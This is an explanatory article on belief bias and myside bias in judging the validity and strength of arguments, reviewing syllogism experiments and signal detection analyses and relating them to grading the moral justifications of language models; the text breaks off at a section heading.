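# Belief bias and myside bias in judging moral arguments, and what they mean for grading a model's justifications

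## Arguments, conclusions and the two biases

In both belief bias and myside bias, a person's opinion of a conclusion affects how they judge the argument for it. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate or produce arguments and evidence in a way that favours one's own position on a disputed issue. Psychologists first described both biases in people, but the biases now also matter to researchers who test the moral reasoning of large language models. Many of these researchers want to grade the reasons a model gives, not the moral conclusion it reaches, but the grader, whether a person or another model, may well have a view on that conclusion.

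### A moral argument and its parts

A short argument makes the vocabulary easier to follow:

1. Buying something one does not need is wrong whenever the money could instead spare a stranger severe suffering.
2. Replacing a phone that still works is buying something one does not need, with money that could instead spare a stranger severe suffering.
3. Therefore, replacing a phone that still works is wrong.

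This is a shorter variant of an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer has made for more than fifty years about giving to aid agencies. Many people reject the conclusion, or at least don't live by it.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises, the statements the arguer asks the reader to accept. Line 3 is the conclusion. In an argument about right and wrong, the conclusion is also a verdict, and the reasons offered for it are its justification. For example, if a user asks a chatbot whether to upgrade a phone and it answers that this would be wrong, that answer is the verdict, and any reasons it gives are the justification.

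An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The phone argument is valid because, if every purchase of a certain kind is wrong and replacing a phone is a purchase of that kind, then replacing a phone must be wrong. Any argument of the form "all F are G, all H are F, so all H are G" is valid whatever its subject, so one can check the phone argument for validity without an opinion about charity.

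An argument can also fail the test and have an obviously true conclusion. For example, everything cruel causes pain; torturing a prisoner for fun causes pain; therefore torturing a prisoner for fun is cruel. The premises look true enough, and hardly anyone doubts the conclusion. But the argument doesn't establish it, because the same pattern would prove that dentists are cruel for drilling teeth, which also causes pain.

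A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. Someone who rejects the verdict on phones can still call the argument valid, and many philosophers would say that this is the right response, but to be consistent they must then deny a premise. They might deny the moral premise, perhaps because they think that giving to strangers is admirable but not a duty, or that people may spend a fair part of their income on their own lives. Or they might deny the factual premise, because they think that the money for a phone would never reach anyone in need, or that the old phone no longer does what its owner needs. These objections are quite different, but neither challenges the inference from premises to conclusion. It is a mistake to say "That can't follow, it's absurd", because an absurd conclusion may be a good reason to think that a premise is false but is no reason to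 think that the inference is faulty.

The same holds for people who only doubt the conclusion. Because the conclusion is true whenever both premises are, nobody can coherently be more confident that both premises are true than that the conclusion is. A reader who gives the verdict on phones a 10 per cent chance of being right can give at most a 10 per cent chance to both premises being true, so they must give at least one premise 55 per cent or less, however plausible each looks alone.

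Validity is not always as easy to check as it is in the phone argument. Take a similar argument: it is wrong not to prevent great suffering when one can do so with little sacrifice; by giving to an aid agency one can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice; therefore it is wrong not to give to an aid agency. This reads just as smoothly, but it is invalid. Someone might prevent the suffering another way, such as by volunteering as a nurse, and then both premises could be true without it being wrong not to give. Critics of Singer have mostly attacked his premises, although some of his own formulations contain a gap of this kind. So people who dislike a conclusion may still miss the flaw in the argument for it.

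### Strength in everyday arguments

Outside philosophy, few moral arguments are valid or meant to be. In "Don't replace the phone, because the money would buy mosquito nets", the reason could be true and the claim false without contradiction. It is more useful to ask how strong such an argument is, meaning how much its premises support the conclusion if one accepts them. Unlike validity, strength is a matter of degree.

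Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, express the support that a reason gives to a claim as a ratio of probabilities:

x = P(reason is true, if the claim is false) / P(reason is true, if the claim is true)

A ratio below 1 means the reason supports the claim, a ratio of 1 means it has no bearing on the claim, and a ratio above 1 means it counts against the claim. In a valid argument, the premises cannot all be true when the conclusion is false, so the ratio is zero, the strongest possible support.

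With the ratio, we can state exactly how two people can agree about an argument and disagree about its conclusion. Suppose both give a reason a ratio of one half. On learning the reason, a person who starts out 20 per cent confident in the claim should move to about 33 per cent, and a person who starts at 80 per cent should move to about 89. They still disagree widely about the claim but agree completely about how strong the reason is. (For a moral claim, the probabilities have to stand for degrees of confidence, and some philosophers would object even to that.) Grading reasons apart from conclusions more or less depends on graders being able to behave like these two people.

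Teachers of informal logic use looser criteria. The philosopher Trudy Govier asks whether the premises are acceptable, meaning reasonable to believe, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they give adequate grounds for it. An irrelevant premise gives no grounds, and even an acceptable and relevant one may not give enough. For many readers, the reason about mosquito nets is probably believable and relevant but not enough to show that the purchase is wrong. Relevance fails more plainly in an example from Wolfe and Kurby (2016), *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, in which someone claims that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

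Wolfe and Kurby's title can mislead readers who come from logic. The paper calls an everyday argument sound when its reason supports its claim. This is a matter of argument strength, and a much weaker requirement than soundness in logic, which takes both validity and true premises.

### Belief bias, myside bias and confirmation bias

A person who calls the phone argument invalid because its conclusion is absurd shows belief bias. So does a person who calls the argument about cruelty valid because torture is obviously cruel. Psychologists have mostly studied this bias with syllogisms, which, like these two arguments, draw a conclusion from two premises. They tell participants to take the premises as given, however odd, and to decide only whether the conclusion follows. This set-up is useful because logic determines whether each argument is valid, whatever the participant thinks of its conclusion,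 so experimenters can count the errors.

Myside bias depends on the judge's own opinion about the issue. Wolfe and Kurby contrast a statement that is merely believable, such as that a flower is pretty, with a deeply held opinion about a topic. Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026), in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, make nearly the same distinction: belief bias concerns the plausibility of a conclusion, and myside bias concerns the reader's own stance on an issue. Researchers mostly study myside bias with everyday arguments about topics such as abortion or genetically modified food. Logic alone usually can't determine the right rating for these arguments, so researchers look for the bias through comparisons, such as between the ratings that supporters and opponents give to the same argument. Myside bias also covers the arguments people produce, so someone who can think of six reasons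 for their own view and one against it may be showing it.

The boundary between belief bias and myside bias is not sharp. As Baccini and Hartmann note, researchers have looked for myside bias in formal arguments too, including syllogisms about abortion. A participant who opposes abortion and reads a syllogism in its favour finds the conclusion unbelievable and also belongs to the other camp, so either label fits. The same is true of most contested moral verdicts. In other cases the two biases are easier to distinguish. Nearly everyone believes that torture for fun is wrong, so belief bias can make a poor argument for that verdict seem better, even though there is no opposing side to speak of. A reader who bought a new phone last week has a personal stake in the phone argument as well as a puzzling conclusion to judge, because if the argument is sound, that reader has done something wrong.

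This difference matters when choosing a group of graders. If graders take opposite sides, their errors should run in opposite directions, and a mixed panel might cancel some of them out. But averaging won't remove the errors that arise when every grader finds the same conclusion believable, because those errors all run the same way.

Confirmation bias is the wider tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis one already has. A mechanic who suspects a flat battery and checks only the things a flat battery would explain shows confirmation bias. The mechanic has no argument to assess, takes no side in a public dispute, and probably does not care whether it is the battery. Some writers treat "confirmation bias" and "myside bias" as synonyms, but Baccini and Hartmann follow the psychologist Keith Stanovich in using "confirmation bias" for the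 testing of hypotheses and "myside bias" for argumentation. That division suits grading, because a grader typically receives a finished text and has little to search for.

### Why evaluators score justifications apart from verdicts

Evaluators have turned to justifications partly because people disagree about verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts. They object that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, and that different ways of pooling people's judgments give different "right" answers, with no principled way to choose among them. Evaluators also look at justifications because a right verdict can rest on bad reasons. A chatbot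 might advise against the new phone because the colour is unlucky. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), adopt a distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has only learned which verdicts are popular may do well on a test and then fail on a case the test didn't cover.

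Several recent schemes grade a model's reasoning rather than its conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a checklist, written by philosophers and other experts, of points that good reasoning should include or avoid. Its rationale is that such dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. Henselmans and colleagues ask a model critical questions about its own argument and score the answers on Govier's criteria. A utilitarian justification, which appeals to consequences, and a deontological one, which appeals to duties, can both score well if each stands up to questioning.

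Graders still have to consider the verdict to some extent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending a reasonable action that coheres with the weighing. The recommendation includes a verdict, though graders would largely check it against the reasons that precede it. Snoswell and colleagues likewise want a model's verdicts to stay within an acceptable range, along with adequate reasons. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable or acceptable, and people on opposite sides of an issue may set the limits differently.

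They also point out that an excellent justification may have had nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. Even a perfectly fair grader of arguments would not solve this separate problem.

All these schemes need a grader to score the justification, either a person or a language model (usually called an LLM judge). Suppose a grader who sees nothing wrong with buying a new phone has to score the phone argument. In principle, the grader can give full marks for validity, which does not depend on whether the conclusion is true, and can assess strength by asking what the premises would support if they were true. Acceptability is harder to score. A grader who sees that the argument is valid and feels sure that its conclusion is false has to think that some premise is false too, and so cannot honestly give full marks if the criterion is truth. The same grader may be able to if the criterion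 is, in Govier's wording, whether a premise is reasonable to believe.

A low mark from a grader who rejects the verdict could reflect an honest judgment about a premise, belief bias or myside bias, and the score alone does not show which. The agreement effect is the difference between the scores that the same justification gets from graders who accept its verdict and from graders who reject it. Whether a grader who rejects a verdict can score its justification fairly depends on how large the effect is and how much of it the graders could defend by pointing to a premise.

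## How belief changes judgments of validity

Bias is easiest to see in judgments of validity, because a doubtful premise cannot justify a low mark for validity. Psychologists have studied belief bias with syllogisms since the 1920s, but many of the early studies were flawed. Some used badly worded problems, and others had the same people rate believability and validity in one sitting, so one rating could influence the other. Most modern work follows a design from Evans, Barston and Pollard's *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983).

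### The 1983 experiments

Evans and colleagues built the arguments in their first experiment from one pair of premises, that no A are B and that some C are B. It follows that some C are not A, since the C that are B cannot be A. It does not follow that some A are not C, because every A might be a C. The two conclusions look similar, and a hurried reader could easily accept either.

If no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is plainly true. It does not follow that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people doubt. If cigarettes and addictive things swap places in the premises, the doubtful conclusion becomes valid and the plainly true one becomes invalid. This gives four kinds of problem, in which validity and believability vary independently. To check their own sense of what is believable,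 Evans and colleagues had 32 other people rate the conclusions from 1 to 7. The one about addictive things averaged 6.25 and the one about cigarettes 2.81.

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each solved one problem of each kind, each on a different topic. The premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words written like a news article, on topics such as police dogs or aid to poor countries. The students were instructed to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. They could take their time, and they explained each answer afterwards.

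The second experiment had 64 students. Some saw only the two premises without the article, some thought aloud, and some did not have to explain their answers, but these variations made no detectable difference. The third experiment had 32 students. Evans and colleagues rewrote its instructions to stress that the conclusion had to follow from the given information alone, and they repeated the rule at the end. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion as valid.

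| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| All, weighted by number of students | 120 | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Logic made a difference. Over the three experiments, students accepted about 72 per cent of the valid conclusions and 41 per cent of the invalid ones. Belief made a larger difference, since they accepted 80 per cent of the believable conclusions and 33 per cent of the unbelievable ones. The two factors also interacted. Believability raised acceptance by 33 points when the argument was valid and by 61 points when it was invalid. In other words, students told valid from invalid arguments much better when the conclusion was unbelievable, and in the first experiment they could not tell them apart at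 all when it was believable. (Psychologists dispute whether this means that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions or whether it comes from the way researchers compare acceptance rates.)

When logic and belief conflicted, students answered only 27, 48 and 43 per cent of problems correctly in the three experiments, which is worse than guessing. Earlier researchers had reported a success rate above 67 per cent on such problems and concluded that belief bias was weak.

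Some students may have objected to a premise, as a reader of the phone argument might, rather than to the conclusion. This possibility matters particularly for moral arguments, but Evans and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause. Most of the students who thought aloud either started from the conclusion or mentioned nothing else. Of those who worked from the premises to a valid but unbelievable conclusion, 70 per cent accepted it.

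### Why belief matters more when the argument is invalid

Evans and colleagues considered several explanations for the interaction. According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. This fits the first experiment well. But in the other two, students accepted believable conclusions 20 and 24 percentage points more often when the argument was valid, so at least some of them must have checked the logic. Students' comments while thinking aloud also count against the account. If unbelievable conclusions made people check the premises, far fewer students should have talked about the conclusion alone when it was unbelievable. The share fell only from 43 per cent for believable conclusions to 38 per cent for unbelievable ones, too little to explain such a large interaction.

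According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people do not fully understand that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them. The invalid conclusions in the 1983 study were all of this kind. The premises about cheap cigarettes neither establish nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes, and people who see no contradiction may go by what they believe. Other invalid conclusions contradict their premises. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it cannot be true that all cigarettes are addictive, even if that sounds believable. If this account is right, the interaction should disappear when the premises always either prove the conclusion or rule it out.

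Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) ran this test in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, and the interaction did disappear. This result is a serious problem for the selective scrutiny account, because someone who never checks a believable conclusion won't notice that the premises contradict it.

However, misinterpreted necessity leaves a large part of the 1983 results unexplained. Students rejected 44 per cent of the valid conclusions that they found unbelievable, even though these conclusions necessarily follow from the premises. Stressing necessity did not help much either, since students accepted 67 per cent of the invalid, believable conclusions in the third experiment and 66 per cent in the second.

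The later experiments by Newstead and colleagues favoured an account based on mental models, in which people imagine a situation that fits the premises and check whether the conclusion holds in it. For example, someone who reads that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive might imagine a world with expensive, addictive whisky and cheap, harmless cigarettes. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true in that world, and because it is also believable, the person stops there. If they had kept looking, they might have imagined a world that still has cheap, harmless cigarettes but where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. The premises still hold there but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. On this account, people keep looking when the conclusion is unbelievable, so they catch more invalid arguments.

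The mental-model account also explains why the interaction disappears when the premises either prove or rule out the conclusion. Every situation that fits the premises then gives the same answer, so looking further makes no difference. But the account still doesn't explain why students in the 1983 study often rejected valid conclusions. A valid conclusion has no counterexamples, so a person who searches carefully should accept it.

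Selective processing theory adds a quick first response, in which people lean towards accepting a believable conclusion and rejecting an unbelievable one before they do any reasoning. Some people simply give that answer, which would explain why people reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The others imagine a situation that fits the premises, looking for one that supports a believable conclusion or refutes an unbelievable one. When the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, both kinds of situation exist, and people tend to find the kind they are looking for. *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001), a study from the period when psychologists developed this theory, found that the effect of belief depended on the logical form of the argument.

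This fits the think-aloud records fairly well. In about four in ten, students mentioned only the conclusion, and in those cases they followed their beliefs on 70 per cent or more of the problems where logic and belief conflicted. Students who started from the premises, as the experimenters had asked, still showed the bias, following their beliefs on 30 per cent of the valid, unbelievable problems and 54 per cent of the invalid, believable ones.

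### Evidence from response times

The accounts also differ on how long people should take to answer. If people accepted believable conclusions without checking the argument, they would answer problems with such conclusions quickly whether or not the argument was valid. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found that they took longer and made more mistakes when validity and believability conflicted.

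Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *When logic and belief collide*, divided participants into three groups by how often they gave the logically correct answer. The least logical group answered quickly, as people would if they relied on a first impression. The middle group took longer, but belief still influenced their answers somewhat. The most logical group showed little bias and took the longest, especially over invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Selective scrutiny implies that people should spend less time on those arguments. The result also fits selective processing slightly poorly, because a search for support should end quickly when the conclusion is believable, and these people apparently kept going until they found the flaw. Stupple and colleagues therefore propose a minor amendment to selective processing.

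*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* reaches a different conclusion, based on how long people spent inspecting the parts of a problem. In its model, people process logic and belief in parallel, notice when the two conflict, and then need time to resolve the conflict. Longer inspection times on conflict problems fit this model and an amended version of selective processing about equally well, so these times alone probably cannot show which is right.

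Stupple and colleagues grouped people by their answers and then compared how long they had taken. Slowness may therefore be a sign of careful reasoning without causing it, so the finding doesn't show that graders should take longer.

### Political and moral conclusions

Almost everyone agrees that cigarettes are addictive, but graders of moral arguments often disagree about the conclusion. The more relevant experiments therefore present the same logical form with conclusions that one camp accepts and the other rejects.

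*(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) reports three such studies on American political issues. It uses "sound" for what logicians call "valid". In the first study, 924 visitors to a psychology website placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and judged 16 arguments. Half the arguments were valid. Half had conclusions that suit liberals, such as that abortion is not murder, and half had conclusions that suit conservatives, such as that tax increases harm the economy. The instructions were much like those used in 1983.

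Participants judged 73 per cent of the arguments correctly, and the odds that they would call an argument valid were about 8.6 times as high when it was valid. Each unit towards the conservative end of the ideology scale multiplied the odds of accepting a conservative argument, relative to a liberal one, by 1.49. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because validity has only two values, whereas the effect of ideology accumulates along the scale. Each unit raised acceptance of conservative arguments by about 4 percentage points and lowered acceptance of liberal ones by about the same amount. Liberals and conservatives erred in opposite directions, and each group was better at spotting flawed arguments for the other's conclusions.

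The second study, with 1,489 people, used more conversational arguments. In one, a judge believes that if a living thing is not a person, one may end its life. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody may end the life of a fetus. The argument is invalid because her first belief applies only to living things that are not persons. A reader who opposes abortion may well miss this error. Participants first practised on four easy arguments and learned the right answers, but they judged only 53 per cent of the political arguments correctly, when guessing would give 50. The third study gave the same arguments to a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives, who got 56 per cent right.

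In both studies, participants answered on a six-point confidence scale. Validity moved their ratings by 0.66 points in the second study and 0.55 in the third, whereas a one-unit difference in ideology moved them by less than 0.1. In the third study, the effect of ideology appeared only for conservative conclusions. Gampa and colleagues call the effects modest but persistent. Participants' low scores in both studies also mean they had little understanding of the logic for ideology to disrupt.

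Studies elsewhere and on other issues have found similar effects. Julia Aspernäs, a psychologist at Linköping University, and colleagues tested political issues that included asylum, climate change, gender-neutral education and the role of markets in schools. According to PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning*, participants attended a training session and were told to set their beliefs aside, but still judged more arguments correctly when the correct answer suited their ideology. Aspernäs stresses that they found flawed reasoning on both the left and the right. In the two experiments reported in *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick, 2020), liberals and conservatives each accepted more of the conclusions that fitted their own views. Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism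 impair logical reasoning*, found the effect across four studies, with environmental attitudes as well as political ideology, and it persisted when participants were paid for accuracy.

Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues studied how people's views on abortion affect their reasoning about it. According to Jarrett (2018), in *“My-side bias” makes it difficult for us to see the logic*, they recorded the views of 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, most of them university students. The participants then judged the validity of 36 syllogisms, some neutral and others with a pro-life or pro-choice conclusion, with instructions to take the premises as true. They had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own position and rejecting invalid arguments for it. The effect was statistically significant but modest. It seemed stronger among people with more pro-life attitudes and, surprisingly, among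 those who had studied logic.

Political views make no detectable difference to judgments of validity when the content has no political meaning. Liberals and conservatives in Gampa and colleagues' third study did equally well on arguments about invented festivals and surgical plans, and both Aspernäs's group and Keller and colleagues found that ideology affected judgments only when the content was political. Even then, partisan conclusions seem to distort judgments less than everyday conclusions that nearly everyone finds false. Based on the figures from Gampa and colleagues' first study, people at opposite ends of the seven-point ideology scale would differ by only about 24 percentage points in how often they accept a given kind of argument, even if one unit of ideology is a full step on that scale. Believability made a difference of 47 percentage points in the 1983 study. This comparison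 is rough, because the participants and the logical forms differed.

The partisan figures may also understate the bias of a grader who firmly rejects a particular verdict, because a person's place on a political scale only loosely predicts their views on marijuana or capital punishment. In the third study, liberals' average agreement with the liberal and conservative conclusions differed by only 0.39 of a point, compared with 1.48 for conservatives. Many of the liberals therefore had no strong objection to the conclusions they were expected to reject, which may be why the study found no clear bias against liberal arguments among conservatives or in favour of them among liberals.

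## Whether belief alters discrimination or only leniency

People accept more arguments when they believe the conclusion. Belief might make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, an ability psychologists call discrimination. Or they might tell them apart as well as ever but say "valid" more readily, which psychologists call response bias. In the 1983 results, students separated valid from invalid arguments much better when the conclusion was unbelievable. This seemed to show a loss of discrimination, but it was measured by subtracting one acceptance rate from another, which can mislead.

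### Felt strength and the cut-off

Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory and perception, keeps the two possibilities apart. It starts from the idea that reading an argument leaves a person with an impression of how well the conclusion follows, somewhere on a scale from very weak to very strong. Valid arguments leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones. The person has a cut-off on this scale and says "valid" whenever an argument feels stronger than that. (Psychologists call this impression "argument strength". It belongs to the reader, though, and may differ a lot from how much the premises really support the conclusion, so "felt strength" is a less confusing name.)

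Nobody can observe the felt strength or the cut-off directly, but researchers can work them out from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid arguments that a person accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of invalid arguments that the same person accepts. A lower cut-off raises both. The standard measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, z(0.93) is about 1.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average felt strength of valid arguments and that of invalid ones. Someone with a d′ of 0 cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the two averages. It is 0 for someone who leans neither way, negative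 for a lenient person and positive for a strict one. The formulas for d′ and c assume that felt strength follows a bell curve with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments.

Now imagine a person whose d′ is exactly 1 whatever the conclusion, but who uses a lower cut-off for believable conclusions.

| Conclusion | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1 | 0 |
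| Believable | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1 | −1 |

The two conditions differ only in leniency, but comparing acceptance rates can make it look as if this person reasons better about unbelievable conclusions. The gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments is 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and only 24 for believable ones. It shrinks because a person who already accepts most valid arguments has little room to accept more of them, but plenty of room to accept more invalid ones. Testing more people doesn't help, since a larger sample only makes the false difference look more certain.

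### Confidence ratings and the shape of the curve

The example shows that the subtraction can go wrong, but it goes wrong only if felt strength really works as the theory assumes. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, used a different model, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or does not. Suppose people detect valid and invalid arguments equally often, with probability D, and otherwise guess "valid" with probability g. Then:

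H = D + (1 − D)g

F = (1 − D)g

Subtracting gives H − F = D, whatever the value of g. If this threshold model is right and people detect both kinds of argument equally often, the plain difference in acceptance rates is a good measure of reasoning. Klauer and colleagues did not assume equal detection, and they too warned against relying on the plain difference. When they applied their model to 22 earlier studies, they found the data too sparse to decide between accounts of belief bias. Their richer experiments, which also varied how ready people were to say "valid", gave results that were still consistent with belief affecting discrimination.

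The two models predict different results when someone becomes more lenient. Plotting H against F gives one point for each level of leniency, and the line through these points is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. In the threshold model, extra guessing adds to H and F in fixed proportion, so the ROC is straight. In signal detection theory it is curved. The person in the table moves along such a curve, from an F of 31 per cent and an H of 69 to an F of 69 and an H of 93. On a straight line with a constant gap of 38 points, H would be 107 per cent at the second point, which is impossible.

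To draw an ROC, researchers need the same people's answers at several levels of leniency, and the easiest way to get them is to ask people how sure they are. On a scale from 1, "very sure invalid", to 6, "very sure valid", researchers can count only the 6s as acceptances, then the 5s and 6s, and so on. Each count uses a different cut-off, so one set of answers gives five points on the curve. If belief affects discrimination, the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions should lie on two different curves. If it affects only leniency, they should lie on the same curve, with the believable ones further along.

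### The case for response bias alone

In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit found curved ROCs for judgments of syllogisms, which is evidence against the threshold model. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on nearly the same curve. The researchers concluded that belief changes only how readily people say "valid".

The second experiment in *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) shows how much the method of analysis matters. Its 38 participants accepted 86 per cent of the valid and 61 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 68 and 32 per cent when the conclusions were unbelievable. Subtracting the invalid rate from the valid rate suggests that people did clearly better with unbelievable conclusions, by 36 points to 25. The simple formula gives a d′ of 0.94 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.80 for believable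 ones, a small gap, and the full ROC analysis found no reliable difference. The criterion moved a long way, from 0 for unbelievable conclusions to about −0.68 for believable ones.

Rotello and Heit found a similar fault in another common measure. Many studies compare problems on which logic and belief point to the same answer with problems on which they conflict, and find that people do worse when there is a conflict. Call the rates for believable conclusions H_B and F_B, and those for unbelievable conclusions H_U and F_U. With equal numbers of each kind of problem, the advantage on problems without conflict comes to:

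½[(H_B + F_B) − (H_U + F_U)]

The belief effect is the acceptance rate for arguments with believable conclusions minus the rate for arguments with unbelievable ones. It is positive whenever people call arguments with believable conclusions valid more often, even if they reason equally well about both kinds. In the 2010 data it is about 23 percentage points. So when students do worse than guessing on conflict problems, as they did in 1983, their low scores confirm that belief sways their answers but don't show that it damages their reasoning.

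Another of the 2010 experiments supports this. Participants judged abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, after the experimenters told one group that 85 per cent were valid and another that only 15 per cent were. If we treat the first group's conclusions as believable and the second's as unbelievable, accuracy is 74 per cent on the "no conflict" problems and 44 per cent on the "conflict" ones. Expectation alone produced this pattern, since none of the conclusions was actually believable or unbelievable.

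If Dube, Rotello and Heit were right, most theories of belief bias explain an effect that doesn't exist, since nearly all of them predict that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that the ROC is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most studies, and that belief bias is more than response bias. Asking for confidence ratings may change how people decide, and then a curve drawn from ratings would be weak evidence about ordinary yes-or-no judgments.

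### Time, difficulty and a forced choice

Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, accepted the new method and found that belief does affect discrimination under some conditions. They drew separate ROCs for simple and complex syllogisms, and believability affected accuracy only on the complex ones. In their second experiment, this effect disappeared under time pressure and among people with low cognitive capacity. This fits accounts in which an unbelievable conclusion prompts a search for counterexamples, because a hurried or less able person can't search for long.

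The same researchers then tried a design in which leniency should make no difference. In Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants saw two syllogisms and had to pick the valid one. A general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help, because they have to choose exactly one, and if the two conclusions are equally believable, belief favours neither. Signal detection theory predicts that a person with a d′ of 1 would choose correctly about 76 per cent of the time, however lenient they are with single arguments.

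In the first two of five experiments by Trippas and colleagues, belief had no detectable effect. In the third, they changed the display so that participants could view only one set of premises at a time, and participants judged arguments with unbelievable conclusions more accurately than those with believable ones. The fourth and fifth experiments repeated this result and linked it to differences in people's cognitive ability and inclination to think analytically.

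The two null results are hard to interpret. Showing people two arguments side by side may have removed the effect by letting them compare the arguments' forms directly and notice a difference they would otherwise have to find by imagining situations. Or belief may have only a small effect on discrimination, which appears only under the right conditions. Either way, how people use an argument depends on what they can compare it with, so results from single arguments may not carry over to pairs.

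### Pooling the evidence

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, jointly analyzed the individual answers of 993 people from 22 studies that had collected confidence ratings, including the 2010 and 2013 experiments. Dube was one of the seven co-authors, so the team included people who had argued on different sides.

Their main concern was that many earlier analyses had pooled everyone's answers before fitting a curve, which can distort d′ even when each person fits the theory perfectly. For example, two people can both have a d′ of 1 when a strict one accepts 31 per cent of valid arguments and 7 per cent of invalid ones, and a lenient one accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Their average rates are 57 and 28 per cent, which give a d′ of only 0.76. If people's leniency varies more for one kind of conclusion than for the other, pooling can create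 a false difference in discrimination or hide a real one.

For the pooled rates from the 1983 experiments, the formula gives a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, so a shift in the criterion alone does not explain the difference. Some of that gap may come from pooling, but the published rates are not enough to work out how much.

Trippas and colleagues avoided the problem with a hierarchical model, which estimates discrimination and cut-offs separately for each person and allows for differences between studies and between forms of syllogism. Average discrimination was 0.67 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.62 for believable ones, on a version of d′ that allows valid and invalid arguments to differ in spread. Given the data, a difference of practically zero was about seven times as probable as before. But each estimate could be off by about 0.16 either way,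 so a modest average difference remains possible.

Trippas and colleagues also found that the spread of felt strength was about the same for valid and invalid arguments. Dube, Rotello and Heit had found unequal spreads, which distort the results of the simple formula for d′. When Trippas and colleagues pooled the data across participants, unequal spreads reappeared for unbelievable conclusions, which suggests that pooling had produced the earlier finding. A separate experiment with 125 people recruited online also supported equal spreads, without using confidence ratings. Participants picked the one valid syllogism out of two, three or four, or else the one invalid syllogism, and did about equally well at both tasks, as they should if the spreads are equal. So researchers can usually calculate d′ from yes-or-no answers, provided that they model each person separately.

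An average can still hide groups that err in opposite directions. In the largest of the 22 studies, 182 of the 191 participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how many days do 5 workers need to make 5 widgets? The tempting answer is 5, but the right one is 100. Trippas and colleagues compared the 111 people who solved at least one problem with the 71 who solved none.

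| Group | d′, unbelievable conclusions | d′, believable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one problem | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Solved none | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The people who solved at least one problem discriminated better on both kinds of argument, but they lost about a third of their advantage over guessing, measured by d′, when they believed the conclusion. The others discriminated poorly, and belief made little difference. A sample that mixes the two groups will show a smaller effect than the more reflective group alone. A reanalysis of the 2013 experiment on time pressure found a similar pattern. The probability that people discriminated better on unbelievable conclusions was 93 per cent in the group without a time limit and 4 per cent in the group with ten seconds per problem.

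Dividing people by test score doesn't show that reflection causes the difference, and this reanalysis covers just one study. Still, its result matches those of the separate experiments on difficulty, time pressure and forced choice, so the effect is probably real for people who reason carefully.

### A lower cut-off or a stronger impression

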